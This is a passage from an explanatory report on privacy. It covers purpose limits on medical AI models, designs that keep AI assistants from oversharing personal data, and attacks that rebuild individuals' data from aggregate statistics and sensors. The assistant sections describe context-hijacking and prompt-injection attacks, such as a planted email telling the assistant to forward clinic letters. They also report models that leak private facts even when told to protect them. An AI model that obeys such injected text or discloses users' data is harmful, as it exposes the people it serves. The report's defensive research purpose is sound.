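The wording of the purpose matters almost as much. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose, but an occupational health company could claim that screening job applicants for depression is medical care, just as Foresight's team could claim that heart attacks are a Covid-19 topic. A narrower purpose, such as helping psychiatrists diagnose their own patients, would keep the model out of hiring, but it would also stop another hospital from adapting it to detect Parkinson's disease, which also affects speech. One way to decide borderline cases would be to borrow the German court's re-collection test and ask whether the patients would have given their recordings for the new use. Most volunteers would probably have agreed to Parkinson's research, but hardly any would have agreed to use by an insurer.

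That test would preserve a lot of the reuse that makes medical data valuable. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier go further and argue that purpose limits would promote research by protecting against abuse of the results. There is some support for this, because people do withdraw data when they distrust where it may go. In 2021 the government planned a new national collection of GP data, then shelved it after more than a million people opted out in a single month. But a rule about models wouldn't necessarily bring those people back, and few of them would have heard of it.

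Enforcement is the weakest point of purpose limits. A detector like the hospital's is a file that anyone can copy in seconds, and a purpose written in its licence does about as little to restrain a buyer as the purpose label on AUTOPSY's decrypted car data. The limit is much easier to enforce if the model stays in an environment that answers requests from registered clinics and logs each one. That environment could refuse an insurer, with the purpose limit defining which uses are allowed and separation providing a way to block the others.

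### Where the EU's rules are heading

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records from across the EU inside secure environments. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. It permits uses such as training algorithms and prohibits others, such as making decisions about job offers and insurance terms. Users may download only results that are not personal data, which could include an anonymous model. The prohibitions clearly cover what users do with the records, but it is less clear that they would apply to someone who buys a model trained on the records and never had access to the records themselves.

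The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would loosen the GDPR instead. The Commission wanted to drop the case-by-case compatibility test for research and to stop counting data as personal for any organisation with no realistic means of identifying the people in it. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a more limited step that September, when it held that coded data is not always personal data for whoever receives it. Under the Commission's wording, a company that received coded hospital records without the key could often have treated them as outside the GDPR and trained models on them without any purpose test. The gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe would then begin before anonymisation, with records as detailed as those of the mother of three. The EU's data-protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The package is still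 under negotiation, so the existing definition and test remain in force.

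## AI assistants: deciding which personal data a model may see

Foresight's researchers needed approval once, for one project. An AI assistant that can read someone's email, calendar and medical notes needs a new decision, each time it sends a message, about which records the purpose justifies using. A committee could not review every message, so designers leave the decision to a model, to the user, or to rules that software enforces.

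### A table for two on Friday

Suppose Priya asks her assistant to book dinner on Friday for herself and her friend Sam. In Nissenbaum's contextual integrity framework, the sender is the assistant, acting for Priya, and the recipient is the restaurant. The subject is Priya or Sam, depending on the fact, and the type of information ranges from a phone number to a diagnosis. The transmission principle is that the restaurant gets what it needs to hold the table and serve a safe meal.

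| What the assistant can read | Where it came from | May the restaurant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's name and phone number | Her contact details | Yes, to hold the table |
| She is free from 7.30 | Her calendar | Yes, as a time |
| She has a job interview at 5 | Her calendar | No |
| She is allergic to peanuts | Her medical notes | Yes, but not the hospital letter that mentions it |
| She takes antidepressants | Her medical notes | No, she told her doctor in confidence |
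| Sam has coeliac disease and has lost his job | Sam's email to her | "One gluten-free meal" may go, but not the rest |

The restaurant should have one fact from the medical notes but not another. A rule that blocked access to the whole folder could put Priya in hospital, but allowing access to all of it would tell a waiter about her depression. What to share also depends on the recipient, since a doctor's receptionist could properly ask about the prescription.

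The model behind the assistant receives the records before anything reaches the restaurant. When the model runs on a company's server, as it often does, the records also flow to that company. Filtering outgoing messages protects Priya from the restaurant, but by then the model has already received the records.

### One model selects, another talks

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), an early design from Google researchers, limits what the model can read. Ordinarily, one model holds all of the user's data and has instructions to share only what suits the task. A dishonest recipient can persuade such a model to share more. In the paper's example, a message during a restaurant booking claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age, and the model agrees that this is a small concession.

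They call the attack context hijacking and think it is harder to prevent than attempts to make a model explain how to build a bomb, because a model can always refuse to explain that. Sharing medical details is sometimes right, so an attacker only has to invent a situation in which it would be.

AirGapAgent splits the job between two models:

1. Priya states the task before the assistant contacts anybody.
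2. A selecting model reads the task and all her data, and picks out what the task needs.
3. A second model receives only that selection and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the assistant can put the question to Priya.

Write *t* for the task, *U* for all her data and *q* for the restaurant's question. The selecting model *M* and the talking model *A* then compute

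$$U_{\min} = M(t, U), \qquad \text{reply} = A(q, t, U_{\min}).$$

The first step does not use the question *q*, so nothing the restaurant writes can change which data is selected. A successful attack on the model that talks to the restaurant can extract at most the selected data, *U*<sub>min</sub>.

The researchers invented 20 people, each with 26 personal facts, and tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. The table gives the share of private facts that each assistant protected in the main test, which left out the hardest facts and tasks.

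| Model (2024) | One model, honest questions | One model, under attack | AirGapAgent, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 31% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 35% | 91% |

These models are long out of date, but the argument for the design doesn't depend on them, since a talking model cannot reveal data it never received. The drawback was that the selecting model sometimes left out something useful. With honest questions, Gemini Ultra supplied 99% of the facts the tasks needed when it worked alone, and 89% under AirGapAgent. The design also needs a precise description of the task. When the researchers described only the general area, such as health care, protection during honest questioning fell from 97% to 69%.

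### Instructions hidden in the mail

AirGapAgent assumes that all of the user's own data is trustworthy. That was true of the 26 facts, but strangers write much of what is in a real mailbox. Someone could send Priya a menu that includes an instruction for her assistant to forward her clinic letters. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. If the model that selects the data reads the mailbox, an attacker can reach it by sending a message.

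CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this by separating planning from reading. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to book the restaurant that Sam suggested by email:

1. A planning model sees only her request and writes a short program. It will find Sam's email, extract the restaurant's name, book the table and send Sam the time.
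2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns the restaurant's name.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program and labels each value with its origin and with who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It could refuse, for instance, to send anything from the medical notes to an address that came out of an email.

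A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the program is written before the second model reads the email. The email can still supply a false value, such as the wrong restaurant's name. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of how companies might use the system, contrasts CaMeL's checks with ordinary sandboxing. A sandbox that permits email lets an injected prompt send out secrets in a plausible message, while CaMeL checks where the message's contents came from.

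The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than defences such as limiting the available tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt.

The loss of usefulness is much greater when an assistant has to change its plan as it learns more. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a newer set whose tasks often require unexpected steps. They attribute this to CaMeL's fixed plan. They also found that CaMeL did much worse with GPT-5.6-Sol than with the older GPT-5.

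CaMeL also leaves open the question in Priya's table. Someone has to write the policy, and a policy that lets restaurants see medical notes because of allergies would also reveal the antidepressants. In *OCELOT*, Xie and Li (2026) criticise this kind of system for either releasing a piece of information in full or blocking it, when a vaguer version might have been enough.

### Knowing the norm and keeping to it

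A model that selects data for a task has to judge which data are appropriate to use, and models could make this judgment before they acted on it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 examples of improper data flows from American regulations, research on vulnerable groups and a survey of the public. It expanded each into a short story and then into a record of an assistant's work with the last step missing. In one, John asks his assistant to write to his manager, and his calendar shows lunch with a recruiter.

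The researchers first asked each model whether the information flow was acceptable, then had it write the final message. Given instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 answered 99% of the questions correctly but still leaked the private information in 26% of the messages that did what the user wanted. Some models mentioned privacy in their notes to themselves and leaked the information anyway.

A model that objected to everything would have scored 100%, above the 99% reported, because every flow in the collection was improper. The leak rate is the better measure, but it doesn't estimate how often assistants leak in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult cases. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family at writing the message.

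In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Guangchen Lan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 700 synthetic examples, rewarding them for including the facts a task needed and leaving out the others. The trained models also disclosed less on PrivacyLens, a benchmark they had not trained on, which suggests they had learned something more general than a list of facts to withhold.

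*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter goal for training. It considers two worlds that differ only in one private fact about the user. The assistant succeeds if an observer who knows the assistant, the task and the possible values of that fact cannot tell from the assistant's behaviour which world they are in. Training has to cover everything the observer can see. If it covers only the text of messages, for example, it does not discourage leaks through other behaviour that help with the task.

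Current models are much better at not stating a secret outright. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on bookings and similar errands, with the models instructed to protect privacy. GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the user's condition, religion or money trouble in under 1% of cases, but Muse Spark 1.3 did so in 15%. The remaining failures seem to come more from how models choose what to disclose than from losing track in a long task. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that the number of steps an assistant took had only a weak effect on how much it leaked.

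### Leaks before the final message

An AI assistant may handle personal data carelessly even when its final message reveals nothing it shouldn't. In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) followed the information through every step of 62 tasks for a fictional user, Emma. In one task, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant queries her calendar, contacts and email, and receives the manager's address along with a fertility appointment and messages about IVF.

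The researchers modeled each task as a chain of flows. Emma instructs the assistant, the assistant queries a tool, the tool responds, and the assistant writes to someone. They recorded the five parameters for each flow, and another language model judged whether it broke a norm. Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, between 24% and 40% of the tasks ended with a leak in the final message, but between 82% and 94% involved a violation at some step.

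The higher range needs careful reading, because most violations occurred in Emma's own instructions, which contained more than the task required, and in the tools' responses, rather than through failures of the model's judgement. The results also depend on how violations are judged. For GPT-5, a search for sensitive keywords found violations in 53% of the tasks, while the model acting as judge found them in 82%.

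Still, the leaks along the way have consequences. If the assistant's model runs on a company's server, the company has received the IVF messages even if the manager never does. The assistant may also keep the details after the task ends. *Purpose IR* (2026) describes a user who asks whether they have a meeting reminder. The answer is yes or no, but to find it the assistant may read the sender's name, the office address, a phone number and the full message. All of these can end up in its plans, summaries and long-term memory, where they may be used in a later task.

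Much of the excess data comes from tools, so part of the remedy is to change what they return. A calendar that could answer "Is Priya free at 7.30 on Friday?" would never need to send the assistant the entry for her interview. This moves the boundary to the source of the data, as with the camera that sends only a head count. In both cases, someone must foresee the questions.

### Asking the user and enforcing the answer

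Stanley and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google, took the judgement away from the model altogether. In their system, GAAP, the user decides and ordinary software enforces the decision. Priya does not type her private details into a request but refers to them by name, as in "book it with my phone number". The rest works as follows:

1. The model writes a plan that also refers to the data by name.
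2. GAAP looks up each value itself and labels it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label.
3. Before the plan contacts an outside service, GAAP checks whether Priya has allowed that item to go to that recipient. If she has never decided, it asks her and remembers the answer.
4. GAAP logs every disclosure. If the restaurant later sends a confirmation, GAAP assumes that it may contain whatever the restaurant already knows, and checks again before the assistant forwards it to Sam.

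The company that runs the model counts as an outside recipient too, so the model can read a value only if Priya agrees. GAAP also lets the model see some results and revise its plan, which CaMeL does not allow. The labels on those results then also apply to everything in the new plan.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, and none extracted data from GAAP. They also tested an assistant that used a second model as its judge, and Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the rules. Five of the seven kinds of attack worked against each of these two systems on at least some tasks.

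| Cost | Unprotected assistant | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | | About the same |
| Tasks completed, AgentDyn | | About 10% worse |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Model charges for both sets | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Questions to the user per task | | 1.5 |

For the first two rows, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so these rows measure how much the planning method interferes with tasks, not how many tasks fail because of refusals. They did check permissions in their own 20 tasks, and none failed because of a refusal.

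The number of questions is the harder problem. Without the memory of past answers, GAAP asked an average of 3.8 questions per task. One early task produced 57 questions without the memory and seven with it. Eighty of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so the memory had an unusually good chance to help. People who face many such questions tend to stop reading them, and GAAP enforces their answers even when they approve carelessly.

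GAAP guarantees only that private data won't go to anyone without permission. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant book the wrong night. The guarantee also depends on descriptions of each service, covering details such as who receives an email. The researchers hope volunteers will write and check these descriptions in public.

### Permitted facts that add up

Every design so far checks facts one at a time. If Priya is pregnant, her assistant might ask the restaurant for fully cooked food, pasteurised cheese and no wine. Each request is appropriate to share with a restaurant, but a waiter who sees all three will probably guess that she is pregnant.

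Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They combined ten invented people, ten sensitive facts (such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress) and ten errands that did not require those facts, which gave 950 usable cases. A separate model played an honest but curious recipient, who read only the assistant's reply and made three guesses at the sensitive fact. The researchers took the rate of correct guesses and subtracted the rate when the assistant did not know the fact.

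| Model, told to protect privacy | Stated the fact | Recipient could infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The researchers drew five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the fact, so the rate for a single reply is lower. Most leaks came from trying to be helpful. For example, when booking a hotel for a user with diabetes, an assistant might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without being told to. Asking only whether the room has a fridge would serve the user as well and reveal much less.

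*PrivacyFlow* (2026) explains why a simple filter misses such cases. A check on outgoing messages cannot catch them without information about what the recipient already knows, and a check before the assistant starts cannot account for what the assistant will gather and combine. The second criticism applies to AirGapAgent, which selects data at the start. The timing of actions can also reveal information, for instance if the assistant changes a calendar entry just after reading a confidential email. The problem grows when several assistants each hold part of the information, which *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls compositional leakage.

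OCELOT, Xie and Li's system, responds by putting a budget on inference. Let *S* be the secret and let the recipient's view be everything the recipients have seen, on the assumption that they may compare notes. If the budget is *B* bits, OCELOT aims to guarantee that

$$\max_s \Pr(S = s \mid \text{view}) \;\le\; 2^{B} \max_s \Pr(S = s).$$

If there are 16 equally likely medical conditions, a recipient's best guess starts with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. With a budget of two bits, that chance can rise to at most 1 in 4, however many messages the assistant sends.

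A small model on the user's machine marks the sensitive items in each outgoing message and suggests vaguer versions. A fixed program then checks the markings and assigns each version a privacy loss in bits, which is higher for less trusted recipients. It sends the least revealing version that is still useful and fits the remaining budget. The program assigns the maximum loss to anything the small model has not marked properly, so an attacker who confuses that model should mostly just make messages needlessly vague. Xie and Li allow for a small chance that wrong markings pass the check.

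In tests on five benchmarks, OCELOT leaked less and completed more tasks than five rival defences, and it added 18% to the running time. It never exceeded its budget in 22,585 runs, but this shows only that the accounting works, because the program refuses any release that would go over. Whether recipients learn no more than the budget allows depends on how much of the budget each release is counted as using. Xie and Li set these amounts by measuring how well model attackers could guess, and they acknowledge that this part of the guarantee is empirical. A recipient who knows Priya personally might need fewer hints than those attackers did.

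### The selecting model still sees everything

In AirGapAgent, the model that selects which data to share reads all of Priya's medical notes to decide that the restaurant needs one line of them. AirGapAgent keeps the restaurant's messages from this model so that the restaurant cannot manipulate it. That protects Priya from outsiders, but not from the company that runs the model.

One approach is to select the data on the user's own device. *PrivScope* (2026) describes an assistant in which a local model trims each request before a more capable cloud model sees it. The evaluation used 100 tasks that involved finding a medical provider. In *SlotGuard*, software on the user's machine replaces private details with labelled placeholders, so that the remote model can still reason about them, and restores the real values only locally.

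The drawback is that a device can run only a small model, which may make worse judgments. When Shao and colleagues gave models the full record of an assistant's work, Llama 3 8B, which is small enough for a laptop, correctly answered 31% of the questions about acceptable data flows, while GPT-4 correctly answered 98%. Small models have improved a lot since 2024, but assistants also handle much more personal data now.

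### Whose norms?

The selecting model also needs a standard for which data to share, and people disagree about what it should be. For the AirGapAgent tests, Gemini Ultra decided which facts suited each task, and the researchers checked its decisions. It judged that a recruiter may ask about a candidate's holiday preferences, reasoning that employers need certainty when they schedule shifts, but many candidates would object. The researchers acknowledge that using Gemini's decisions as the answer key also favoured Gemini in the results. PrivacyLens covers only US norms.

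In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that instructing models to follow general privacy norms fails to capture what individual users want. Two of them had worked on AirGapAgent, which let users choose a stricter or looser general instruction. An assistant can instead learn from a user's earlier decisions, but it would also learn from the careless ones.

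GAAP asks the user for permission, which is enough only for the user's own data. When Priya approves a message that mentions Sam's illness, GAAP treats the disclosure as authorised, although Sam told her about it as a friend and was never asked. None of these systems asks the other people whose data is shared, and an assistant would be unusable if it had to contact everyone mentioned in a mailbox before each message. The workable rule is probably to treat other people's information more strictly than the user's own and share only what the task requires, such as the need for one gluten-free meal.

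### What people can use today

Companies already offer assistants with broad access to personal data. Stanley and colleagues mention Amazon's Alexa+, which can place orders and make reservations, and Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Drive and search history. The protections in such products are generally coarser than those described above. Chung and Badhe found no documented task-by-task limits on data use in any of the four built-in systems they audited.

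AirGapAgent, CaMeL, GAAP and OCELOT have been tested only in the laboratory, with invented people, scripted errands and, in most cases, models as the attacker or the judge. GAAP's code is public, but it is a command-line prototype. So there is no record of how well these boundaries work when real users are in a hurry and companies want their assistants to seem helpful.

A company that adopted one of these designs could also remove it. AirGapAgent's selecting step is an instruction to a model, which the operator can rewrite overnight without the user noticing. GAAP is harder to bypass because it can run on the user's own machine and doesn't rely on trusting the model's provider, but whoever supplies the assistant's software could still remove it in an update. Any design that asks the user for permission can also fail if the user is tricked into granting it, for example if a dishonest restaurant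 asks Priya for her medical history "for insurance purposes".

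## Inference from aggregated and indirect signals

An assistant can reveal a diner's pregnancy through three requests that are each harmless on their own. Published statistics can reveal private facts in the same way. When a hospital or statistics office withholds its records and releases only totals, people's privacy depends on nobody being able to work out individual records from those totals.

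Subtracting one total from another is sometimes enough to infer a fact about one person. Suppose a housing association has a dashboard that shows how many residents of a building have diabetes. On Monday the figure is 12. On Tuesday a man moves out, and on Wednesday the figure is 11. His former neighbours can guess that he has diabetes without seeing a medical record. Statisticians call this a differencing attack. Many publishers of statistics withhold counts below 10, but that rule would not help here because both figures are above 10. The neighbours could still be wrong, since a clerk might have corrected a mistake on the same day.

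If a dashboard of aggregate counts has filters, an analyst can learn whether someone in flat 14 has diabetes without waiting for a resident to move and change the total. The analyst can request the number of people with diabetes, then the number with diabetes who live outside flat 14, and subtract.

Differentially private noise hides a change of one person, but only if the operator rations the answers. At ε = 0.1, the noise puts each count off by 10 on average. If the dashboard draws new noise every minute, a neighbour can average the 1,440 readings from the day before the move and the 1,440 from the day after. The difference between the two averages then has a typical error of

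$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 14.1}{\sqrt{1440}} \approx 0.5,$$

or half a person, where 14.1 is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading. The neighbour would guess correctly about five times in six. Privacy budgets exist to prevent this kind of averaging.

### Too many answers, given too accurately

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that subtraction is only one way to extract individuals' data from aggregate counts. They considered a database of *n* people, each with one secret bit, such as 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. An analyst may name any group and receive the number of 1s in it, with an error of at most *E*. They first showed that an analyst who asks about every possible group can correctly reconstruct the bits of all but at most 4*E* people.

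In the proof, the analyst picks any list of guesses that fits every answer to within *E*. Suppose the list wrongly marks *w* people as having diabetes. The true count for those people is 0, so the answer for that group was at most *E*. The guesses give a count of *w*, which is within *E* of the answer, so *w* is at most 2*E*. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people are wrongly marked as not having diabetes, so at most 4*E* guesses are wrong. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the analyst gets at least 960 right.

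Asking about every possible group drawn from 1,000 people would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, so this attack is impractical. The second result shows that if the errors are well below √*n*, the analyst needs only about *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups to recover nearly everyone's data, using linear programming, a standard way of solving large sets of constraints. For 1,000 people, √*n* is about 32 and the number of questions is around 100,000.

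An error of √*n* is tolerable for a large population but too large for a small one. It is 1,000 people, or 0.1%, in a count of a million, but 4 people, or 25%, in a city block of 16.

Statistics offices usually publish fixed tables and don't let analysts specify random groups. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes how later researchers extended the attack to ordinary tables and regression results, but these versions assume the attacker already knows everything in each record except one sensitive field. Systems that answer live queries are more exposed. In 2018 Aloni Cohen and Nissim attacked Diffix, a commercial product that adds noise to its answers. Diffix blocked hand-picked groups, so they selected groups by doing arithmetic on customer numbers, which made the groups practically random. They recovered the targeted customers' loan status with perfect accuracy.

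### Routes from counts of phones

Counts of phones in each area look safer than a database of secret bits, because no count is about a particular person. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this with records from a Chinese city with more than 8,000 phone masts. They reduced a week of data on 100,000 subscribers of a mobile operator, and two weeks of data on about 15,500 users of an app, to the number of people at each mast in each half-hour. They then tried to recover the individual routes.

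A count of three at a mast becomes three unlabelled dots, and the attack has to join each dot to the right dot in the next half-hour:

1. At night it assumes that people stay where they are.
2. By day it assumes that people keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. If *q* is a person's position, the prediction is

$$\hat{q}_{t+1} = q_t + (q_t - q_{t-1}).$$

3. It matches all the predictions to all the new dots at once, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance.
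4. It joins one day's routes to the next day's by looking for routes that visit similar masts.

The attack placed people at the right mast 73% of the time in the operator's data and 91% of the time in the app's. The recovered routes had no names attached, but over 95% had a unique pair of most visited places, usually home and work. Anyone who knew where a colleague lived could pick out that colleague's route and see where else they went.

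Xu and colleagues report that the method's accuracy falls from 99% for 1,000 people to around 50% for 100,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 73% they give as their main result for the same operator's data.

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack and ran it on public data. The original method reached at most 41%, and their improved version reached 54% on the movements of 37 people in Beijing and 32% on taxis in Porto. They concluded that the first paper had exaggerated. Their data was patchy and needed heavy repair, so this is not a fair test either. But groups of about 40 people should have been easier to separate than 100,000, which makes the difference between the two papers' results more significant.

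Xu and colleagues probably also benefited from how they filled gaps in their data. The operator's subscribers averaged 261 records over a week of 336 half-hours, so at least 22% of the positions were missing, and the researchers filled them in by drawing straight lines between known points. An attack that assumes straight-line movement will do well on such points, however the person actually moved. Both teams also worked with a closed population, in which the same people appear in every count and nobody switches off a phone or leaves town. Counts of phones can clearly reveal routes, but an attacker should not expect 91% from a typical release.

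### Who was in the count

Sometimes a person's presence in a data set is itself sensitive. If a hospital publishes the combined movements of its Alzheimer's patients, anyone who can show that a neighbour is among them learns the diagnosis. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested how often an attacker could detect a person's presence in aggregated location data. They took the 10,000 most-used travel cards on London's public transport in March 2010, grouped them, and counted how many people in each group used each station in each hour. They then trained a classifier to tell groups that contained a chosen passenger from groups that did not.

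In the table, 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance, and 1 means the attacker always ranks the right group higher.

| What the attacker knows | Groups of 50 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movements of 1,100 passengers, including the target | 0.94 | 0.83 | Near guessing | Not tested |
| Earlier counts for the same groups, and whether the target was in them | Over 0.9 | Over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
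| Earlier counts for other groups, and whether the target was in them | 0.89 | 0.78 | Near guessing | Slightly above guessing |

The 0.99 for groups of 9,500 is the most striking figure but the least worrying, because the attacker had already seen the same groups in earlier weeks, labelled with whether the target belonged. The classifier could therefore succeed by recognising the group without detecting the target. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) rejects this setting as unrealistic because nobody publishes hundreds of counts labelled with one person's membership. The setting in the first row is more plausible, since a phone company or an app maker does know where many people have been. D'Silva and colleagues note that more recent attacks need less of this knowledge, or none.

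People with regular habits were easier to detect. With groups of 1,000, the same-groups attacker scored 0.97 on a Monday's counts and 0.80 on a Saturday's. San Francisco taxis, which go wherever customers send them, were much harder to detect than commuters.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The largest demonstration came from the US Census Bureau, which had published the data itself. It counted 308,745,538 people in 2010 and released more than 150 billion statistics about them, many for single city blocks. The Bureau considered the individual records too sensitive to publish in full, even after removing names and swapping some households between places. It released only a 10% sample of them, with no area smaller than 100,000 people, a limit it did not apply to the statistics.

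Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild the records. Sex, 38 age bands, 63 racial categories and Hispanic origin allow 9,576 types of person. For each block, let *x*ₖ be the unknown number of residents of type *k*. Every published figure *a* is a sum over some set *S* of types, so

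$$\sum_{k \in S} x_k = a, \qquad x_k \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

A commercial solver then finds whole numbers that satisfy all these equations. For one block with 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama, the tables together determine all 16 records. For example, one table shows only one man aged 67 to 69, and another shows only one white man of that age. Anyone who knows a man of that age on the block can therefore learn that the census recorded him as white.

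A block might have several solutions, so the researchers had the solver search for the two that differed most. In 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents, it found only one solution. An attacker could run the same check and so know which blocks' solutions were certain.

The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers linked them to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They first used commercial marketing data from around 2010, then an ideal list taken from the census itself. If a block had only one woman aged 45 to 49, linking her name to the rebuilt record revealed her race and ethnicity.

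### Chance or breach

In its early account of the experiment, the Census Bureau said that an attacker with ideal data could correctly identify roughly 180 million people, or 58% of the population, according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

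The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau's experiment was like a clinical trial without a control group. Census blocks contain many people of common ages, and neighbours are often of the same race, so even invented records will match somebody. In their simulation, chance alone would have produced most of the reported matches. Defending the paper, Ruggles argued that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the rebuilt data was wrong.

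Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, added that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records. The check for a single solution largely resolves this objection, because across the whole country no other solution could change the race or ethnicity of more than 20.1% of the records.

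The disagreement over accuracy is partly about how closely age must match. The rebuilt records agree with the true census responses for 46.6% of people if age must match exactly, and for 91.9% if it only has to fall in the right band. Ruggles's claim that most of the records are wrong is therefore true only for exact ages, and age bands are enough to single out many people on a small block.

Abowd and colleagues concede part of the objection. They added the missing control, a guesser who assumes that everybody has the most common race and ethnicity on their block. With commercial data, the guesser was right 45.9% of the time and the attack 41.2%. They reply that the tables breach confidentiality when they allow a correct inference about a person that would have been impossible without that person's record, and that a national average doesn't test for this. If 96.7% of a county is white, guessing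 that a resident is white reveals nothing about their census form, because the guess would be just as good if they had never returned it.

The analysis covered 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from their block's majority, who were the only person of their sex and age band there, and whose block had a single solution. With ideal data, the attack made a guess for 2.4 million of them and got 95.2% right, while the majority guesser got 2.5% right. With the commercial data, the attack correctly identified about 560,000 people.

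That is a real breach for people who stand out from their neighbours, but it affects far fewer than 180 million people. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers. This is only modest reassurance, because someone who did it secretly would have no reason to announce it. A stronger criticism is that an investigator who already has someone's name and address often knows their race too. Abowd and colleagues reply that the method would work for other published details, such as whether a child is adopted or a household has more people than its lease allows, but they did not test these.

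### Sensors that pick up more than their purpose

All of these attacks begin with information about people. A sensor installed for another purpose can also reveal what people do, and a boundary that covers only cameras and microphones does not prevent this.

An electricity meter read once a month gives one number, while a smart meter that records every 15 minutes gives about 2,900, enough to show when a household wakes, goes out and sleeps. Since the 1980s, engineers have been able to tell appliances apart by the size and timing of jumps in power use. In 2012 Ulrich Greveler and colleagues in Münster read a meter every two seconds and could sometimes tell which film was on television. This worked only if the television's power use followed the brightness of the picture and other appliances did not mask the changes.

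The best-documented misuse relied on much less detailed data. For more than a decade, Sacramento's electricity utility searched its customers' records for unusually high consumption, which police took as a sign of indoor cannabis growing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped bring a lawsuit over the practice, counted more than 33,000 tips to police. In November 2025 a California court ruled that the programme broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data. High consumption was weak evidence, since an old heater or an electric car can also cause it, but the utility already had everyone's data and could search it at almost no cost.

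Wi-Fi can identify people who carry no device. Phones and laptops send reports to modern routers about how the signal arrives, and the routers use them to aim it. A body in the room changes those reports, which are unencrypted, so anyone within range can record them. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported in 2025 that they could identify 197 volunteers this way with almost 100% accuracy. Their system was first trained on how each volunteer affected the signal in that setting, so it could recognise a returning employee but not identify a stranger. WhoFi, a system from Rome published the same year, reached 95.5%, but its test data covered only 14 people.

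Motion sensors can pick up speech because sound makes objects vibrate. In 2014 Yan Michalevsky, Dan Boneh and Gabi Nakibly used a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, to recognise some spoken digits. A sensor that takes 200 readings a second can directly capture frequencies only up to 100 hertz, below most voices, but higher tones leave distorted traces that a model can learn to recognise. Android 12 later limited apps to 200 readings a second unless they declare a special permission. The 2014 attack worked within that limit, and Android grants the permission without asking the user.

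In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, did something similar with a computer mouse. High-resolution optical sensors detected a desk's vibrations while speech was playing, and their software recognised the speech with 42% to 61% accuracy. They needed a sensitive mouse, a thin desktop, a quiet room and software that receives rapid mouse data, as many games do.

Sensor permissions do not prevent inference from indirect signals. Android puts its microphone features in a sealed sandbox, while an ordinary app can read the motion sensors without asking for permission. A better rule would restrict how much detail each sensor gives an app, since a step counter, for example, does not need 200 readings a second.

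### Traits and names from scattered text

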